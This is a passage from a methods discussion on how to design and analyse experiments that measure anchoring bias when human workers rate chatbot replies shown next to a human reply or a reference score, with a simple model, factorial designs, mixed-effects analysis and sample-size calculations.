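A simple model shows what an anchoring effect would add. Let r be the rating, m the reference value, q the quality of the chatbot's reply as the worker sees it, and q_ref the quality of the reference reply. Let k be the strength of a pull towards the reference value, from 0 for no pull to 1 for a worker who always types m. Then

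log r = log m + (1 − k)(log q − log q_ref)

If m is 100 and a reply is half as good as the reference, a worker enters 50 without a pull. With k at 0.4, the rating rises to 100 × 0.5^0.6, or about 66. A reply twice as good as the reference would get about 152 instead of 200, because the pull lowers ratings above the reference value.

If m changes to 200, the worker with no pull enters 100 and the worker with k at 0.4 enters 132, both double their earlier ratings. Researchers who check only whether ratings change in proportion to the reference value will conclude that everyone follows the instructions, and will miss the pull. The pull appears only in the spacing between ratings, which is too narrow when k is above 0. To measure k, researchers would need to know from another source how far apart the replies are in quality.

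The model's equation is also the same whether the number changes the worker's answer or the text changes the worker's opinion of the chatbot's reply. Suppose that a worker ignores the size of the number but, having just read the human reply, sees the chatbot's reply as more like it. On the logarithmic scale, the perceived quality moves 40% of the way from q to q_ref. The worker then follows the instructions exactly and enters 66, the same rating as before.

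### Four groups on a scale from 0 to 100

A fixed scale from 0 to 100 avoids both problems. The researchers describe the ends in words, for instance "makes no sense as a reply" and "could not be better". Workers can then rate a chatbot's reply without seeing a human reply or its score, so the researchers can show or hide either one. The ends of the scale may attract some ratings, but they are the same for everyone, so they cannot cause a difference between groups.

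The basic design crosses two factors, whether workers see the human reply and whether they see its score. All four groups read that a person also replied to the conversation. What follows depends on the group:

- Neither: nothing more.
- Text only: the person's reply.
- Number only: the statement that an earlier rater gave the person's reply 100.
- Both: the reply and the statement.

The 2020 screens called the human reply the "standard response", which hints at its quality even without a number. A neutral description such as "a person's reply" would avoid this. Workers in the text-only group may still privately give the human reply a score, because the design controls only what they see. The researchers could ask them for that score at the end, when asking can no longer affect their other ratings.

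The following averages are invented.

| | No number | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No human reply | 60 | 68 |
| Human reply | 55 | 73 |

Comparing only both cues with neither, as in 2020, gives a difference of 13 points. With all four groups, the average effect of the number is

((68 − 60) + (73 − 55)) / 2 = (8 + 18) / 2 = 13

and the average effect of the text is

((55 − 60) + (73 − 68)) / 2 = (−5 + 5) / 2 = 0

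The interaction is the difference between the number's effect with the text and its effect without the text, 18 − 8, or 10 points.

The text's average effect is zero in this example because two opposite effects cancel out. The human reply lowers ratings by 5 points when it appears alone, perhaps because the chatbot's reply looks worse beside it, and raises them by 5 points when the number is also shown. A researcher who reported only the average effects would wrongly conclude that the text does nothing. The separate effects matter as much as the averages, especially to someone deciding whether to remove the number from a screen that already includes a human reply.

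Very different results could produce the same 13-point difference. If the averages were 60 with neither cue, 73 with the text alone, 60 with the number alone and 73 with both, the text would explain the whole difference. If the average were 73 with both cues and 60 in the other three conditions, neither cue would have an effect without the other, much as Onuki and colleagues found for weights.

### Better numbers, worse replies

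Like the 2020 study, the basic design has the weakness of using only one number, 100. This is the top of the scale, so it can only pull ratings upwards, and it implies that the human reply is perfect. A second version could use a high and a low number instead. Researchers usually place these above and below the average answer of people who saw no anchor, as the handbook chapter *Anchoring effect* explains. If that average is 60, the numbers could be 80 and 40.

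Using two numbers also separates the effect of a score's size from the effect of seeing any score. Suppose workers' ratings average 60 when they see no number, 63 when they see an 80 and 53 when they see a 40. The difference between the 80 and the 40 then shifts ratings by 10 points. The two groups that saw a number average 58, slightly below the 60 of the group that saw none, which suggests that seeing a score also makes people slightly stricter. In the recommender experiments, ratings moved by 0.17 to 0.35 points for each point of difference in the displayed prediction. At that rate, 80 and 40 would produce ratings about 7 to 14 points apart.

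The human reply should vary too, as the references did in the translation experiment. Reddit conversations often have several replies, so a separate group could rate them, and the researchers could then choose a good one and a poor one for each conversation. Combining three number conditions (none, 40 or 80) with three reply conditions (none, poor or good) gives nine groups.

The researchers can use real scores, because among twenty people who rate the same human reply, one may well give it 80 and another 40. They can then truthfully tell workers that "an earlier rater gave this reply 40", although workers may doubt it if the reply is obviously excellent.

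Three further controls would each answer a narrower question:

- An unrelated number. Workers read that the conversation is number 80, or number 40, in the collection. If this moves ratings as much as a score of 80 or 40 does, the digits are enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* lacked this control.
- The same score in other digits. One group sees "80 out of 100" and another "8 out of 10", following Wong and Kwong. Workers who understand the score should respond to both in the same way.
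- A verbal label. Workers read that an earlier rater called the human reply "excellent" or "poor". To make the comparison with a number fair, the researchers should first ask other workers what score they would associate with each word. If "excellent" means 90 to most people, the label should compete with a 90.

In the last part of the task, every worker should rate some new replies and re-rate some earlier ones, all without seeing a human reply or a score. This tests whether the cues' effects persist, and it needs no extra groups.

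### What each account predicts

The accounts of anchoring make different predictions for these conditions. Psychologists developed most of these accounts for questions with numerical answers, so extending them to chatbot ratings takes some guesswork. The last row describes workers who treat the cue as information about how strictly they should rate, which is not necessarily a bias.

| | Unrelated number | Human reply alone | "Excellent" alone | New replies after the cues disappear |
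|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits held in memory | Pulls ratings | No effect | No effect | Effect fades |
| Insufficient adjustment | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Scale distortion | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Effect fades |
| Selective accessibility | Little effect | Raises or lowers ratings | Raises ratings | Little effect |
| A learned standard | No effect | Raises or lowers ratings | Probably changes ratings | Effect lasts |

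Insufficient adjustment and scale distortion look alike in the table because both need a number on the rating scale, but their effects should differ after a delay. If a worker sees a score of 80 for one reply and then rates several others without seeing scores, the effect of a distorted scale should fade gradually as the scale returns to normal. If the worker instead starts each rating from the displayed score, the effect should stop as soon as the score is gone, unless the previous rating becomes the new starting point.

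An effect of selective accessibility is most likely to appear in the replies that workers rate twice. If a cue made someone notice a particular reply's strengths, those strengths may still come to mind ten minutes later. New replies should be unaffected because workers have not seen them before. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, people compared thirteen objects with random numbers before estimating any of their sizes, so twelve other questions separated each anchor from its estimate. Moving from the lowest to the highest anchor still raised the estimates by 234 metres, on a range of 1 to 1,000. This supports a lasting effect on individual items, although people could also have remembered the anchor or an estimate they had already formed. Chatbot raters could likewise remember their first ratings, so some should see the repeated replies only after a long gap.

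Answering the question takes more than one column. For example, a strong effect of "excellent" would count against the accounts that require a number, but a worker might mentally convert the word into a 90. It would help to see whether workers who say they did this show a larger effect.

### Assignment and analysis

The researchers should assign each worker at random to one group and keep that worker in it until the cues disappear. Showing everyone all the conditions would require fewer people, but someone who has seen a score of 80 will still remember it on the next screen. When Onuki and colleagues showed 168 people a high and a low anchor in turn, they found no significant differences, even for the combination that had produced a difference between separate groups. Only about 20% of them changed their first estimate.

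Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if workers drop out. Workers who read an extra reply for every conversation may quit more often, and those who remain may be more patient than workers in the other groups. The researchers should report how many people left each group. They should also avoid splitting the results by working time, because the cues can affect how long workers take.

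For the analysis, the basic model is

rating = β0 + β1 N + β2 T + β3 N T + worker + conversation + reply + noise

N is ½ if the number is on the screen and −½ if it is not, and T does the same for the text. With this coding, β1 and β2 are the average effects of the number and the text, and β3 is the interaction. The invented averages above give β0 = 64, β1 = 13, β2 = 0 and β3 = 10. (If N and T were 0 and 1 instead, β1 would be 8, the effect of the number without the text. Papers should state which coding they use.)

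The worker, conversation and reply terms are random effects. They treat the people and texts in the experiment as samples from a larger population, because researchers want to generalize beyond them. Without the conversation and reply terms, the conclusions would apply only to the texts used in the experiment.

The cue's effect can also differ between conversations, so the model should allow for that. *Anchoring without scale distortion* shows how much doing so can change the uncertainty. In an exploratory analysis, a person's previous estimate seemed to raise the next one by about 35 metres for every 1,000. The 95% confidence interval was 13.6 to 56.7 metres when the model treated this effect as the same for all thirteen objects, and widened to between 1.6 and 67.8 when the effect could vary by object.

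Adding workers doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using only a few conversations. If the number's effect varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment with ten conversations has a standard error of at least 3.2 points, even with thousands of workers. With 50 conversations, the minimum is 1.4 points.

The researchers should preregister the few comparisons that will decide their conclusions, such as the number's effect, the text's effect and their interaction for overall ratings of coherence. They should also state in advance which workers they will exclude and when they will stop recruiting. *Anchoring without scale distortion* had a preregistered exclusion rule and dropped 13 estimates above 3,000 metres.

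The researchers also have to state in the plan whether they will analyze raw scores or their logarithms, since an interaction can appear on one scale but not the other. Suppose the average ratings are 50 with neither cue, 60 with either one alone and 72 with both. The number adds 10 points without the text and 12 with it, so there is an interaction in the raw scores. But it raises the average by 20% in both cases, so there is no interaction in the logarithms. Raw scores are the natural choice on a fixed scale, but the researchers should decide before they see the results.

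### How many workers?

The required number of workers depends on the size of the effect and on how much workers' average ratings differ within a group. Assume a standard deviation of 25 points for these averages and an effect of 14 points, as on the joint screen in 2020. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each of two groups needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 14² ≈ 50 workers

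Detecting an interaction of 14 points requires about 100 workers in each of the four cells. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the random error of four averages instead of two. The experiment therefore needs about 400 workers in total, instead of the 100 needed for the simple comparison.

By the same calculation, the 2020 comparison of groups of 18 and 22 people had about a 40% chance of detecting a 14-point effect. Statistically significant effects in small experiments tend to be overestimates, so researchers should plan for a smaller effect. Halving it to 7 points quadruples the required sample size, to 200 people per group for a simple difference and 400 per cell for an interaction.

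The invented example shows how much the requirements differ within a single experiment.

| Effect | Size in points | Workers per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Number, averaged over both text conditions | 13 | 29 |
| Both cues compared with neither | 13 | 58 |
| Interaction | 10 | 196 |
| Text alone compared with neither | −5 | 392 |

Detecting the average effect of the number takes the fewest workers per cell because all four cells contribute to the estimate. If the text has only a small effect by itself, an experiment with 100 workers per cell could easily miss it. A nonsignificant result would then be poor evidence that the text has no effect, so the researchers should report the confidence interval and state the largest effect within it.

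The standard deviation of 25 is an assumption that a pilot study should check. Workers may differ less on a fixed scale than in magnitude estimation, because they can't enter a number like 500. With a standard deviation of 15, detecting an effect of 14 points would take only 18 workers per group, or 36 per cell for an interaction of the same size.

Shorter tasks would also make the experiment cheaper. Suppose workers' general levels vary by 15 points and each rating has 20 points of noise. A worker's average then has a standard deviation of 15.1 after 150 replies and 15.7 after 20, so the extra 130 replies add almost no precision to this comparison. At the pace of the 2020 workers, rating 20 replies for readability and coherence would take about eight minutes instead of nearly an hour. The researchers could pay many more people for the same money and give each one a different random selection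 of replies, so that the experiment still covers all the conversations.

The experiment would also need fewer workers if everyone rated a few replies before any cue appeared, because the analysis could then adjust for how generous each worker was at the start. If these first ratings correlate at 0.7 with later ones, the adjustment removes about half the variance and so halves the number of workers needed. But rating replies first may also settle how people use the scale and make them harder to anchor. To test whether this weakens the effect, half the workers in each group could skip the first ratings.

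### Would a different chatbot win?

In the following invented example, two systems have nearly equal ratings.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 62 | 58 |
| A score of 80 | 71 | 69 |
| A human reply | 56 | 60 |

The score moves every rating halfway to 80, which raises ratings by 10 points on average but leaves A ahead. The human reply lowers ratings by only 2 points on average, yet it puts B ahead, perhaps because B's replies happen to resemble what the person wrote. A researcher who looked only at average ratings would think the score mattered more and would miss the change in ranking.

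Scale distortion predicts the first of these patterns, while selective accessibility allows either. The model needs terms that combine the system with N and T to test whether the gap between the systems changes with the cue.

This test can be more precise than the comparison of averages because each worker rates both systems. The gap between a worker's two scores is unaffected by that worker's general tendency to rate high or low. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points across workers, 50 people per group are enough to detect a change of 5.6 points in the gap. Differences between conversations add uncertainty. To account for this, the researchers can repeatedly resample both the workers and the conversations in their data and count how often each system comes out ahead.

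If the order changes, the researchers will need a separate standard, such as ratings from the people who took part in the conversations, to decide which order is right.
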